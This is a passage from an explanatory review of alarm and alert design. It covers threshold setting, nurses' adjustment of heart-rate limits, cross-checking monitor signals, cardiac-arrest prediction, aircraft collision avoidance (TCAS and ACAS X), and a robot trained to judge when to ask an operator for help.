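People using the strict ordinary alarm let the fewest faulty containers pass and were the best at telling faulty containers from good ones. People using the four-stage system were better at telling them apart than people using the sensitive ordinary alarm, but did not let significantly fewer faulty containers pass. The three-stage system had a clear advantage over the sensitive alarm in the earlier experiment, but its advantage was not significant in this one. No system affected how many orders participants completed.

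The strict alarm succeeded even though it missed about 8 of the 30 faults by itself, while the sensitive one missed about 1. People ignored so many of the sensitive alarm's signals that they missed more repairs than its extra sensitivity made possible. Someone who answers a random 43% of those signals will leave about 18 of the 30 faults unrepaired.

The payment scheme favoured the strict alarm, however. It penalised missed faults and unnecessary repairs equally, and under those penalties the cut-off formula from signal detection theory puts the best threshold at about 1.35. The strict alarm's threshold was about 1.1, and the sensitive alarm's was far lower. If a missed fault had cost ten times as much as an unnecessary repair, the best threshold would have been about 0, close to the sensitive alarm's, and participants would have had good reason to answer every signal. The experiment is therefore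 good evidence against setting a threshold too low and relying on the operator to filter out false alarms, but it is much weaker evidence about dangers for which a miss is disastrous.

The researchers think few companies would sell an alarm designed to miss events, because the companies could be liable. They recommend four alarm stages as a compromise, because the system still signals every doubtful case and most people learn to ignore the lowest level.

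### When another level stops helping

The students who ignored the lower warnings and answered the upper ones had in effect turned four stages back into two. This was sensible because they could only repair a container or leave it, so a third or fourth level had no separate action to go with it. Shurtleff had likewise found no significant differences among systems with four, six and eight stages in 1991.

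Another level is useful if it should change the operator's response. In the example with 52 warnings and 16 alarms, under the cost rule, the operator should treat the two differently only if a miss is between about 0.14 and 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is five times as bad, she should act on both. The levels could still help her decide which signal to deal with first, or which to check before acting. A nurse who can glance at the patient, walk over or call a doctor may have a use for three levels.

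Rare dangers are a more serious problem. Both experiments made 30% of containers faulty so that participants would see enough faults in a short session. If only 1 reading in 1,000 were dangerous, then with the same two cut-offs, 0.1% of warnings and 1.6% of alarms would be true. If the second cut-off were raised until 88% of alarms were true again, the alarm level would catch fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous events. A likelihood alarm can convey no more certainty than the sensor reading provides, and a mediocre sensor's reading provides very little when the danger is rare.

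### Can people find a good threshold?

The Berlin researchers chose the strict alarm's threshold for their participants, but operators who set their own thresholds have to find a good one themselves.

In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (2010), Botzer, Meyer and colleagues tested whether people could do this. In their first experiment, 72 engineering students decided whether to produce or discard each product based only on a red or green light. The students set the threshold that turned the light red and could change it after every ten products. The researchers told them what share of the products were faulty (15% or 85%) and how many points they would lose for each kind of error (50 for one and 120 for the other).

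One group received nothing else. A second group saw the hit rate and false-alarm rate that the threshold would produce as they moved it. A third group saw the predictive values, which are the share of red lights and the share of green lights that would be right.

The next table gives thresholds as ln(β), the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at the cut-off. Higher values mean fewer red lights.

| Faulty products | Costlier error | Best setting | Average with predictive values | Average with hit and false-alarm rates |
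|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Miss | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 15% | False alarm | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 85% | Miss | −2.6 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| 85% | False alarm | −0.9 | −1.7 | 0.0 |

People who saw the predictive values adjusted well to the number of faults but almost ignored the costs. When the costlier error changed from a miss to a false alarm, they moved the threshold by about 0.2, although the best setting moved by about 1.7. People who saw hit and false-alarm rates paid more attention to the costs but adjusted too little for the number of faults.

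Participants lost the fewest points with predictive values, an average of 8.7 per product, compared with 9.9 with hit and false-alarm rates and 11.8 with neither. Only the difference between predictive values and neither was significant. The groups spent equally long choosing, so the information seems to have helped directly. A second experiment with 57 students gave similar results.

Many participants used the same rule of thumb, looking for a setting that made them about 95% sure of one kind of answer and about 85% sure of the other. The rule works tolerably when faults are common, but Botzer and colleagues point out that it would lead to extremely high thresholds when faults are rare. On the general ward described earlier, a nurse who insisted that 80% of alarms be true would need a threshold that caught only about 0.2% of dangerous events, compared with 44% for the best threshold.

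Botzer and colleagues therefore advise designers to calculate thresholds and set them automatically where they can. But they also cite a 1998 experiment by Lehto and colleagues, in which people who adjusted their own thresholds performed nearly as well as people whose thresholds a computer had optimised, even though they moved the threshold the wrong way about 30% of the time. In some tasks, a range of settings near the best one must be almost as good.

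### Events too rare to learn from

The students in these experiments knew how common faults were and the penalty for each error, but real operators usually know neither. Meyer and Sheridan (2017) point out in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that users who set their own thresholds react strongly to false alarms, which distorts their choice, and have difficulty collecting the information they need to choose well.

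The obstacles reinforce each other when the danger is rare. Suppose an alarm with a d′ of 3 monitors for an event that happens once a month. It catches 95% of these events and gives ten false alarms a day. The operator raises the threshold, so the alarm now catches 80% and gives about two false alarms a day. She notices the drop in false alarms on the first afternoon. The alarm also misses one more event every six or seven months on average, and she may not connect that miss with a change she made half a year earlier.

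In this example, the new threshold prevents about 1,700 false alarms for each extra miss. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed event causes, but her experience gives her almost no evidence about how many events the alarm misses. If ten real events occur in ten months, an alarm that catches 80% of real events still has an 11% chance of catching all ten.

Letting users set their own threshold has advantages. In *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds*, Wiczorek and Zirk (2019) used a simulated computer-security task to compare a sensitive warning system that had a fixed threshold with one whose threshold users could choose. People who could choose trusted the system more, felt less overloaded, responded to more of its warnings and performed better. They preferred high thresholds, and those more willing to take financial risks chose higher ones.

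The fixed system in that comparison had a low threshold, the kind that did badly in the 2020 Berlin experiment. Users may have done better because they chose a higher threshold. If so, a designer could have given everyone the same benefit by raising the fixed one. The link with financial risk-taking also raises a safety concern, because the right threshold depends on the harm to patients or passengers, not on the operator's willingness to take financial risks.

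### Different users, different tasks

Even a well-informed designer might not find one setting that suits everyone. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, give the example of collision warnings for new drivers. New drivers overlook hazards, which is a reason to warn them more readily than experts, but they may also brake suddenly at a false warning that an expert would ignore. Wet roads could change which of these effects matters more. Designers can find out which threshold works best only by taking measurements with the actual system and its actual users.

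They tested the general idea with a simulated spell-checker. Forty-seven participants each corrected two easy passages and two difficult ones, with a sensitive setting for one passage at each difficulty and a stricter setting for the other. In an easy passage with 13 misspelled words, the sensitive setting highlighted all 13, along with 9 correct words. The stricter setting highlighted 7 of the misspelled words and 3 correct ones, so each setting made 9 errors.

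The setting made little difference on average. Participants left 6.8 errors in an easy passage with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the stricter one. But the stronger editors left 30% fewer errors in easy passages with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did slightly better with the stricter one. In difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the stronger editors did about equally well with both.

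The 30% figure comes from one of several subgroups, so the true effect may well be smaller. The researchers ran eight tests of whether the best setting depended on ability alone, and only one was significant (p = 0.04), which could easily be chance. The evidence that it depends on ability and difficulty together is stronger, since three of four tests were significant and the fourth was close.

The 35 participants who preferred one setting were not significantly more likely to pick the one with which they had made fewer errors. Better spellers chose no better than others, and neither did people whose errors differed greatly between the settings. Participants had used both settings within an hour and had plenty of errors to learn from, so they had far more feedback than a nurse or pilot gets about a rare emergency.

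Gadala and colleagues also cite Meyer and Sheridan's point that once users can adjust an alarm, an organisation can blame some of the alarm's failures on the person who set it. A manufacturer may therefore have reasons to offer adjustable thresholds whether or not users can set them well, and many such products come without guidance.

### What nurses do with heart-rate limits

Hospitals give some idea of how people use adjustable limits at work. Fidler, Pelter and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, analysed the 23,624 heart-rate alarms in the month of San Francisco recordings that Drew and colleagues had used for their alarm count. The default limits were 50 and 130 beats a minute.

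Staff changed the limits for 51% of the 337 patients who had any heart-rate alarms. The first change typically came after 8 alarms and 17.9 hours, although the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses recommends customising limits within an hour of taking over a patient's care. The more often a patient's alarm sounded, the sooner staff changed the limits. Many changes came around 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., at shift change, when hospital policy required a review.

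The changes to the heart-rate limits were small, with a median of 5 beats per minute for the upper limit and 1 for the lower. In one case, a nurse lowered a limit from 50 to 48 after two alarms in five minutes, but the patient's heart rate then kept dipping just below 48, and the alarm sounded 41 more times in 2.6 hours. Patients had a median of 0.46 heart-rate alarms an hour before the first change and 0.65 after it, but the difference wasn't significant.

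This looks like the same timid adjustment that Botzer and colleagues saw in their students. But patients whose limits stayed at the default typically had only four alarms in a stay of about a day, so many of them may have needed no change. Staff may also have adjusted limits just as patients were getting worse, in which case there would have been even more alarms without the adjustment. The hospital programmes described earlier, which prompted or trained nurses to customise limits, also had modest or uncertain effects.

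A nurse who lowers a heart-rate limit by one beat a minute may not want to lose the warning. A graded alarm might make larger changes feel safer. Fidler and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a single beep below 50 beats a minute, two beeps below 43, and a continuous alarm below 35 that sounds until someone silences it. Nurses would no longer have to choose between a full alarm and silence at 49, but the monitor would still have beeped all afternoon for the patient whose heart rate hovered around 48.

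They also describe using an adjustable limit to signal improvement. For a patient with atrial fibrillation and a fast heart rate, like the one who set off more than 15,000 heart-rate alarms, staff could raise the lower limit to 100 and the upper limit to 150. The lower alarm would then alert the nurse when treatment had brought the rate down.

### Alarms that operators set for the job in hand

Industrial operators have long invented alarms of this sort. Emilie Roth and three colleagues observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian nuclear power plants during normal operation. In *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, a talk about the study, Roth said the work was more like solving problems than waiting for something to happen. Operators removed meaningless changes from their displays, made important information stand out and created information that the designers hadn't provided. They did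 this in both an older control room with analogue instruments and a somewhat more computerised one.

An operator filling a tank may want to open a valve when the level reaches 60%. The plant's engineers set the high-level alarm at 90%, where the tank is in danger of overflowing, so it would sound too late to help her. If she lowers the limit to 60% for half an hour, she can attend to something else until the alarm sounds.

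*Method and apparatus for user-initiated alarms in process control system* (Guerlain, 2002), a patent that Honeywell filed in 1996, describes why operators need alarms they can set themselves. Operators often wait to act until a value reaches a certain level well within its safe limits, while hundreds of other alarms and screens compete for their attention. Some left the doors of paper chart recorders open to remind themselves which readings to watch. In extreme cases, operators got around security controls to change the engineers' safety limits, and then risked forgetting to change them back or to tell the next shift.

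Alarms that operators set for themselves avoid most of the obstacles that make safety limits hard to set. An operator who wants to know when a tank reaches 60% doesn't have to estimate how common a danger is or how bad a miss would be. She knows why that level matters and expects the tank to reach it within the hour, so nearly every such alarm will be true and useful. If she picks a poor value, she finds out the same day. The machine still compares one reading with one number, but the operator accounts for context by choosing a number that fits what she is doing.

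Guerlain's proposed solution keeps these reminders separate from the safety alarms. The operator selects a reading on the screen, enters a temporary limit and chooses a message, a sound or a graph as the signal. She can combine conditions, such as a high level and a low flow. The engineers' limits remain in force, and the next shift can check a list of active reminders.

The patent reports no trial of the design. Such an alarm could still be late because, in one version, the system checks the chosen reading only at an interval the operator sets, from 1 to 60 minutes. If a tank is filling by 2% a minute and the operator picks 15 minutes, an alarm set at 60% could come when the tank is nearly 90% full. Operators also have to think of setting the alarm, which takes time during an upset and is impossible for a fault that nobody expects.

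## Alerts based on several signals, predicted harm or expected benefit

A machine needs more information than a single reading provides to account for context without the operator's help. The smallest useful addition is a second signal that can confirm or contradict the first.

### Checking a heart-rhythm alarm against blood pressure

If an ECG electrode comes loose, the trace can go flat and set off the alarm for a stopped heart. A pressure sensor in an artery will still show a pulse with every heartbeat. A nurse who looks at both traces can see that the heart is beating, but a monitor that analyses only the ECG cannot detect this.

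In *Reducing False Alarm Rates for Critical Arrhythmias*, Aboukhalil, Nielsen and colleagues automated this comparison and tested it on recordings from 447 intensive-care patients. Reviewers judged 5,386 alarms for life-threatening rhythms and found 42.7% of them false. For each alarm, the program examined 17 seconds of the blood pressure signal, including 4 seconds after the alarm. It cancelled a stopped-heart alarm if no gap between pulses was longer than three seconds. For the other alarms it mainly checked the pulse rate, and it usually kept the alarm if the pressure signal was too poor to judge.

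| Alarm | False at the start | False alarms cancelled | True alarms cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped heart | 90.7% | 93.5% | 0% |
| Extremely slow heart rate | 29.3% | 81.0% | 0% |
| Extremely fast heart rate | 23.1% | 63.7% | 0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation or tachycardia | 79.6% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 46.6% | 33.0% | 9.4% |

Aboukhalil and colleagues report that the overall false-alarm rate fell to 17.2%, but they divide by the original number of alarms, including the cancelled ones. About 24% of the alarms a nurse would still hear would be false. The gap is wider for stopped-heart alarms, where the reported rate is 5.5% but about 39% of the remaining alarms would be false.

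The check did badly on ventricular tachycardia, probably because a heart in that rhythm can still produce a fairly normal pulse. It cancelled one true alarm for about every three false ones, which is far too many for a rhythm that can be fatal. Aboukhalil and colleagues therefore suggest not applying the check to those alarms. About 28% of the remaining alarms would then be false, and the check would have cancelled no true ones in these recordings.

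The check cancelled none of the 54 true stopped-heart alarms in the recordings, but a check that cancels about 5% of such alarms in the long run could do the same by luck. Hu (2019), in *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, considers it unacceptable to miss any true critical alarm. Showing that a check cancels fewer than 1 in 1,000 true alarms would take about 3,000 true alarms with none cancelled, or roughly 2.3 million hours of monitoring at the rate in these recordings.

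A check of this kind also can't catch real events that set off no alarm. Aboukhalil and colleagues estimate that there were 200 to 300 of these in their data.

Many patients have no pressure sensor in an artery. In the San Francisco units, Drew and colleagues had a pressure signal for only 28% of the rhythm alarms they judged. But they could judge 94% of the alarms from the seven ECG channels alone, so the extra evidence was often already available to the monitor. The monitors in Aboukhalil and colleagues' study analysed only one channel, by the hospital's choice, which may have made the original alarms worse than necessary.

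### Why the second signal should fail differently

Signal detection theory shows how much a second signal can add. If two signals each have a discriminability of d′, and r is the correlation between their errors, the best combination of the two has

combined d′ = d′ × √(2 / (1 + r))

Two independent signals with a d′ of 2 give a combined d′ of 2.83. On the general ward described earlier, with an adjusted cut-off, that would reduce missed events from 56% to 27% and false alarms from 1.6% to 1.3% of safe occasions. If the signals' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined d′ is only 2.31. If the errors always occur together, the second signal adds nothing. A large movement can disturb both an ECG electrode and an arterial sensor, so their errors aren't fully independent.

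Another approach is to measure what causes the errors. In 2026, *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* reported that adding a motion sensor to a wearable ECG cut its false-positive rate from 14.0% to 4.7%. At about 100,000 heartbeats a day, the lower rate would still produce about 4,700 false alarms daily.

Removing errors made less difference in *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, also from 2026. Patients had a median of 74 alerts a day, and removing faulty readings lowered this only to 67. Filters based on how far a reading was out of range, and for how long, lowered it to 5. Most of the original alerts therefore seem to have been nuisance alarms, though the count doesn't show whether the filters also removed any that mattered.

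### Predicting a cardiac arrest

SuperAlarm, a program from Hu's group, uses combinations of alarms to predict cardiac arrest. It searches past records for sets of alarms that often occur together before an arrest but seldom occur in other patients. A rhythm alarm together with a blood pressure alarm is more worrying than either alone, and oxygen alarms at successively lower limits can reveal a downward trend. The inputs are still threshold crossings, but no single crossing triggers the alert, and staff can see which alarms made up the pattern.

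Newer systems use the whole medical record. In *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, Gim, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial system that computes a new risk score whenever staff enter a vital sign or laboratory result. They ran it on records of 30,487 intensive-care admissions at a hospital not involved in developing it, and compared it with NEWS2, a standard warning score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Without raising more alarms than NEWS2, the new system flagged a larger share of the moments in the 12 hours before a cardiac arrest, by 37 percentage points.

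This is a large improvement, and the system ran unchanged on the new hospital's data. But two of the researchers work for the system's manufacturer, and no clinician acted on the scores. At the alarm rate used for the comparison with NEWS2, the score first crossed its threshold a median of 72 hours before the arrest. A nurse can use an alert three days ahead to identify a very sick patient, but not to tell that the patient's condition has changed since the previous night.

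The system's measured accuracy also depends on what counts as an arrest. Of the 2,782 events, 2,129 were deaths without any attempt at resuscitation, and the records didn't show which of these followed a decision to withdraw treatment. Deaths that staff expect may be easy to predict but impossible or inappropriate to prevent. For arrests in which staff attempted resuscitation, the system had an 87% chance of scoring a moment before an arrest above a safe one, compared with 96% for all events. It was still much better than NEWS2, which had a 72% chance for the same group.

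### Fixed time limits in aircraft collision avoidance

A cockpit collision warning has to tell pilots how to respond to danger as well as predict it. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) has given airline pilots such instructions since the 1990s. It issues a traffic alert to help them spot a nearby plane, and a resolution advisory if they need to climb, descend or change their vertical speed.

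*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the fixed rules that produce these warnings. TCAS projects both planes forward in straight lines at their current speeds. It issues a warning if the time to their closest approach and the predicted distance between them are both below set limits. To select an advisory, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then chooses the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that achieves the required separation.

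The rules work well in simulations, where TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one plane had it, and about 62 if both had it and their pilots followed the advisories. According to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), international standards require a system to cut the risk to at most 18% of its original level against an unequipped plane and 4% against an equipped one. TCAS cut it to about 13% and 2%.

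Its main weakness is unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace, because a straight-line projection doesn't account for what the other pilot is about to do. Suppose one plane is flying level at 10,000 feet, another is climbing through 8,500 feet at 2,000 feet a minute, and their paths cross in 45 seconds. The projection puts them at the same height at that moment. But if the second plane is due to level off at 9,000 feet, it will do so in 15 seconds and pass safely below.

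TCAS has so many rules that changing them proved difficult. According to Katz and colleagues, even a small change can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict, so every change needs extensive analysis.

### A table of expected costs

The replacement, ACAS X, uses a table that its developers compute before the plane flies. For each situation, the table gives the expected penalty for staying quiet and for each possible advisory, and the system selects the option with the lowest penalty. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 advisories plus "clear of conflict", which means the pilot doesn't need to do anything.

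In the version for airliners, five quantities describe a situation: the height difference between the planes, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory, and the time until the planes are too close horizontally. A probability model predicts how the situation may change, allowing for random manoeuvres by the other plane and variable delays in the pilot's response. A collision carries a very large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a much smaller one.

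The developers fill in the table by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. In a toy version, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and each advisory a penalty of 10. The planes collide if the height gap is zero when they meet. In each time step, the other plane drifts up one level, stays put or drifts down one level, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. An advisory moves the pilot's plane one level away.

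| Height gap | One step left: stay quiet | One step left: best advisory | Two steps left: stay quiet | Two steps left: best advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 260 | 135 | 80 |
| 1 | 250 | 10 | 70 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |

With one step left and a gap of 1, staying quiet carries a 25% chance of collision, for an expected penalty of 250. An advisory removes the risk for a penalty of 10. The entries for two steps left use these results. With a gap of 2, the gap has a 25% chance of shrinking to 1, where the best choice has a penalty of 10, so staying quiet has an expected penalty of 2.5.

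The last row shows the effect of planning ahead. If nobody ever acted, a gap of 2 with two steps left would end in a collision 1 time in 16, for an expected cost of 62.5. Because this exceeds 10, the ordinary cost rule would sound the alert immediately. Waiting is the better choice in the table because an advisory one step later would still work and will usually be unnecessary.

In flight, the system also allows for sensor error. Suppose two steps are left and the tracking data give a 60% chance that the gap is 2 and a 40% chance that it is 1. Weighting the table's entries by these probabilities gives an expected penalty of 29.5 for silence and 11 for an advisory, so the system issues an advisory. If it had used only the most likely gap, it would not have issued one.

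Katz and colleagues describe two situations in which silence is the better choice in a simplified version of the table, even though the planes are on course to collide. The first is when both planes are flying level at nearly the same height and there is still time to wait and see whether the other plane ends up above or below, which determines which way to go. The second is in the last moments, when neither a climb nor a descent can prevent the collision. In the simplified version, the penalty would then be 1,000 for silence and 1,010 for an advisory.

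ACAS X appears to produce fewer near collisions and fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that in large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced near collisions, in which planes pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, by 17% to 54%. It also gave fewer alerts overall, and fewer when planes were flying level and safely separated by 500 feet. Moving a threshold along a single trade-off curve could not have reduced both kinds of error.

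However, the costs in the table reflect people's judgment of how many unnecessary alerts a prevented collision is worth, not measurements of harm. The developers spent 15 months adjusting the system and testing the results, looking for a balance between safety and alerts that regulators, manufacturers and pilots would accept. ACAS X makes that choice explicit and applies it consistently.

### Why the probability of trouble isn't enough

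The silence just before an unavoidable collision is an extreme case of a general point. An alert does good only if the person who receives it can change the outcome. Let p be the probability of harm without an alert, H the size of the harm, e the fraction of it that the alert would prevent on average, and C the cost of interrupting the operator. The alert is worthwhile when

p × e × H > C

Suppose a robot's failure counts as a loss of 100 points. One robot is wedged under a rock and has a 95% chance of failing, but a remote operator could prevent only 5% of such failures. Alerting the operator would prevent an average loss of 4.75 points. Another robot is hesitating at a junction and has a 40% chance of failing, and the operator could prevent 80% of those failures by pointing out the right tunnel. That alert would prevent an average loss of 32 points. An alarm based on the probability of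 failure would put the wedged robot first.

The estimate of e has to include every useful response. Even if the operator can't free the wedged robot, she may be able to send another in its place, but only if she knows it is stuck.

Expected benefit also explains why the best time for an alert is often partway through a developing problem. Early on, the problem will probably resolve itself, so p is low. Near the end, p is high, but little can still help, so e is low.

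In hospitals, accurate prediction has not reliably led to benefit. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* studied 571 patients on eight wards, either sending a validated algorithm's alerts to a rapid response team or hiding them. With the alerts, 17.8% of patients moved to intensive care, compared with 18.2% without them. The algorithm could correctly identify patients who were getting worse without providing information the team could use.

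A much larger trial, of a hospital ward warning system called CONCERN, had a better result. The system calculates risk scores from nurses' records. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that nurses who are worried about a patient check more often and at unusual times, and the system makes that pattern visible to the rest of the team. The trial covered 74 units and about 60,000 admissions, with units randomly assigned to have the system or not. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the system, compared with 0.95% in the other units. This is good evidence that some context-based warnings save lives, though the trial can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the extra attention they brought.

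Learned alerts have also sped up treatment, but not always by much. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of sepsis alerts in Thailand. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

Studies without random assignment can make an alert look better than it is. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, 1.06% of the patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest. But a patient whose heart stopped before anyone came could be counted in the second group for that reason, and staff may have skipped patients they thought they couldn't help.

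A system that learns the expected benefit of alerts needs records of what people did after each alert and whether those actions worked. Such records are scarce for bedside alarms. Klopfenstein and colleagues found no public dataset that routinely recorded whether an alarm led to treatment.

### A robot that learns when to ask for help

Robots can collect these records more easily, because software can log each request, the operator's response and the robot's progress afterwards. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used such logs to train a robot that explores tunnels and other rough ground. When the robot gets into difficulty, a remote operator watching its map can place a waypoint for it to head towards.

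The comparison system called the operator when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in over 12 seconds, or when the explored area hadn't grown for 10 seconds. These fixed rules detect trouble reasonably well but don't account for whether the operator can help.

The new system learned from 134 simulated missions by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. It received these rewards:

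| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot explores new ground in a time step | +1 |
| It explores no new ground | −1 |
| It asks, the operator helps, and it makes progress | between 6 and 11 |
| It asks, the operator helps, and it makes no progress | −1 |
| It asks, nobody helps, and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
| It asks, nobody helps, and it stays stuck | +1 |

The reward for successful help depends on Δ, the extra area in square metres:

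reward = 1 + 10 / (1 + e^−Δ)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. The reward is 8.3 for one extra square metre and 10.9 for five, and it hardly grows beyond that.

These rewards only approximate expected benefit. They don't subtract the progress the robot would have made alone, so a request can earn 8 points for help it didn't need. The last row rewards a request because the robot was in trouble, even though the request achieved nothing. The rewards also include no penalty for interrupting a busy operator. Jiang and colleagues checked the first problem by replaying 40 situations in simulation with and without help. Help added an average of 7.7 square metres, so it was usually worth having.

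During training, the network also learned to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with a person's help. Learning these predictions pushes the network to represent the facts that matter, but the predictions don't trigger requests directly. A separate part estimates the total future reward from asking and from carrying on, and the robot asks when asking has the higher estimate. A graph of its decisions shows that requests were most common when the robot was unlikely to progress alone and, among those cases, when help was likely to work.

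This system still uses a threshold, because the robot asks when the difference between two estimates exceeds zero. The threshold now applies to expected reward instead of distance and time.

In one simulated comparison, Jiang and colleagues tested a simpler system that asked for help whenever predicted solo progress was below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness was above 0.2. With simulated expert operators, 199 square metres were explored under the original fixed rules, 219 under the two cut-offs and 232 under the full system. With simulated novices, the figures were 190, 205 and 217. Nearly 60% of the improvement therefore came from applying fixed cut-offs to these predictions instead of the original quantities, and the rest came from learning how a decision now affects what happens later.

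### Testing the robot with 20 people

Jiang and colleagues then had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a real four-legged robot outdoors. Each did three 10-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed rules and one with the learned system. They also had to keep checking photographs of objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch the robot all the time.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned system |
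|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned system, the robot explored 14% more ground and gave 37% fewer alerts than with the fixed rules, and participants reported a lower workload. These three differences were statistically significant, but the differences in recovery time and trust were not. Participants rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful.

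On average, the fixed rules produced about eight successful and nine unsuccessful alerts per session, and the learned system about seven and four. This suggests that the learned system mostly removed alerts that achieved nothing. But an alert counted as successful only if progress came before the next alert. Fewer alerts leave more time for progress between them, so the measure somewhat favours the learned system. The area explored is better evidence because it doesn't have this bias.

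The experiment supports Klein and colleagues' criticism of rigid thresholds, at least for this task. It doesn't show that a robot needs reinforcement learning to avoid them, because the participants never tried the system with two cut-offs. It also can't show how people would respond over months, or whether experienced operators would benefit as much.

### The case for fixed rules

Alerts from the robot's fixed rules made immediate sense because anyone can see that a robot has stopped moving. The scores don't capture this advantage well. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is why participants trusted the fixed rules slightly more, although a difference that small could easily be chance. Their explanation fits the warning by Klein and colleagues in 2004 that more adaptable agents become harder to predict. A better test would ask participants, before each alert, whether they expected one.

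Fixed rules are also easier to test. An engineer can check an oxygen alarm by feeding it readings on either side of 90%. Before ACAS X entered service, its developers ran simulated encounters based on nine months of radar data from across the United States, flew 279 scripted encounters and spent nine months evaluating it in ordinary airspace. The last trial still revealed problems with the traffic alerts. Few hospitals or robot makers could afford testing on this scale.

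But fixed rules aren't necessarily simple. TCAS has so many fixed rules that its engineers struggle to predict the effect of changing one. The ACAS X table is too large for a pilot to learn, but it doesn't change in flight, so the same inputs always produce the same advisory and engineers can test it as thoroughly as their resources allow. A system that kept learning in service would lose that advantage.

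Learned scores can also be badly calibrated. A score of 66 from Gim and colleagues' system doesn't mean a 66% chance of danger, because its developers trained it on data in which arrests were as common as safe periods. If an arrest followed 1 in 200 of the moments it scored, then by Bayes' rule a score of 66 would mean a probability of about 1%. Staff who took the number literally would soon think the system was giving false alarms. Recalibration can correct this, but the correction depends on the base rate, which varies between hospitals.

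Even a well-calibrated score can drift. Gim and colleagues note that earlier algorithms did worse in clinical use than in tests on stored data, and needed new thresholds or fewer alerts before staff would tolerate them. CONCERN learned how a nurse's check at an unusual hour relates to a patient's risk. If the hospital changed its rules on how often to chart, the same entries would mean something else. Retraining is also risky because a system trained on cases where nurses prevented an arrest could learn to treat the warning signs as harmless.

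Fixed limits go out of date too, as the San Francisco monitors' alarms for extra heartbeats did. But anyone who opens the settings can see an outdated limit, and a nurse can correct it in a minute. Someone has to keep comparing a learned score's predictions with patients' outcomes to find out whether it has drifted, and allow for the treatment that the alerts prompted.

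## Choosing what to say, when, and how insistently

The rule for deciding whether an alert is worthwhile uses a single penalty, C, for interrupting the operator, and the robot that learned when to ask for help had no such penalty. In practice, interruptions are more disruptive at some moments than at others. A beep does little harm to a nurse who is tidying a cupboard, but it could cause a mistake if she is halfway through measuring a dose. It is also more disruptive if finding out what it is about takes more work. An agent that could estimate this disruption could choose an alert's wording, timing and volume, as well as whether to send it.

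### An alarm as a request for attention

Woods's 1995 theory of attention treats an alarm as a request to shift attention. The operator has to decide whether to grant the request, but most alarms give her very little information for that decision. In *Graded and Multimodal Interruption Cueing in Support of Preattentive Reference and Attention*, Sarter (2005) describes the paradox that Woods saw in this. People have to stop what they are doing and investigate the alarm to decide whether they should have stopped.

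According to Sarter, Woods set three requirements for a better signal. The operator must be able to notice it while continuing her task. It must give her some information about what has happened and how much it matters. She must also be able to judge it without giving it her full attention. A monitor could meet all three requirements by beeping with each heartbeat and lowering the pitch as the patient's oxygen saturation falls. An anaesthetist could then hear a decline while looking at something else, and tell roughly how bad it was.

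Sarter describes an experiment in which 48 people did a visually demanding air traffic control task while being interrupted with other tasks. One group automatically saw how urgent each waiting task was and whether it would require looking or listening. A second group could ask for this information, and a third couldn't get it. The first group did better at controlling traffic. Participants in all three groups put off visual interruptions the longest, since those competed with the traffic display. But the information about waiting tasks appeared on a screen, so participants had to glance away from the traffic to read it, and the design didn't fully meet Woods's requirements.

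Touch is one way around this. In a simulated battlefield study that Sarter also reports, people chose vibrations on the wrist for critical events and written messages for things that could wait. They thought the number and strength of the vibrations showed urgency well. The vibrations appealed to them partly because they were rare and so hard to miss, which would probably change if every alarm used them.

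Insistence can also change as a problem develops. In a driving simulator, collision warnings that grew stronger with the danger gave drivers a larger safety margin. Drivers trusted these warnings more and responded inappropriately to nuisance alarms less often, with no sign of extra annoyance.

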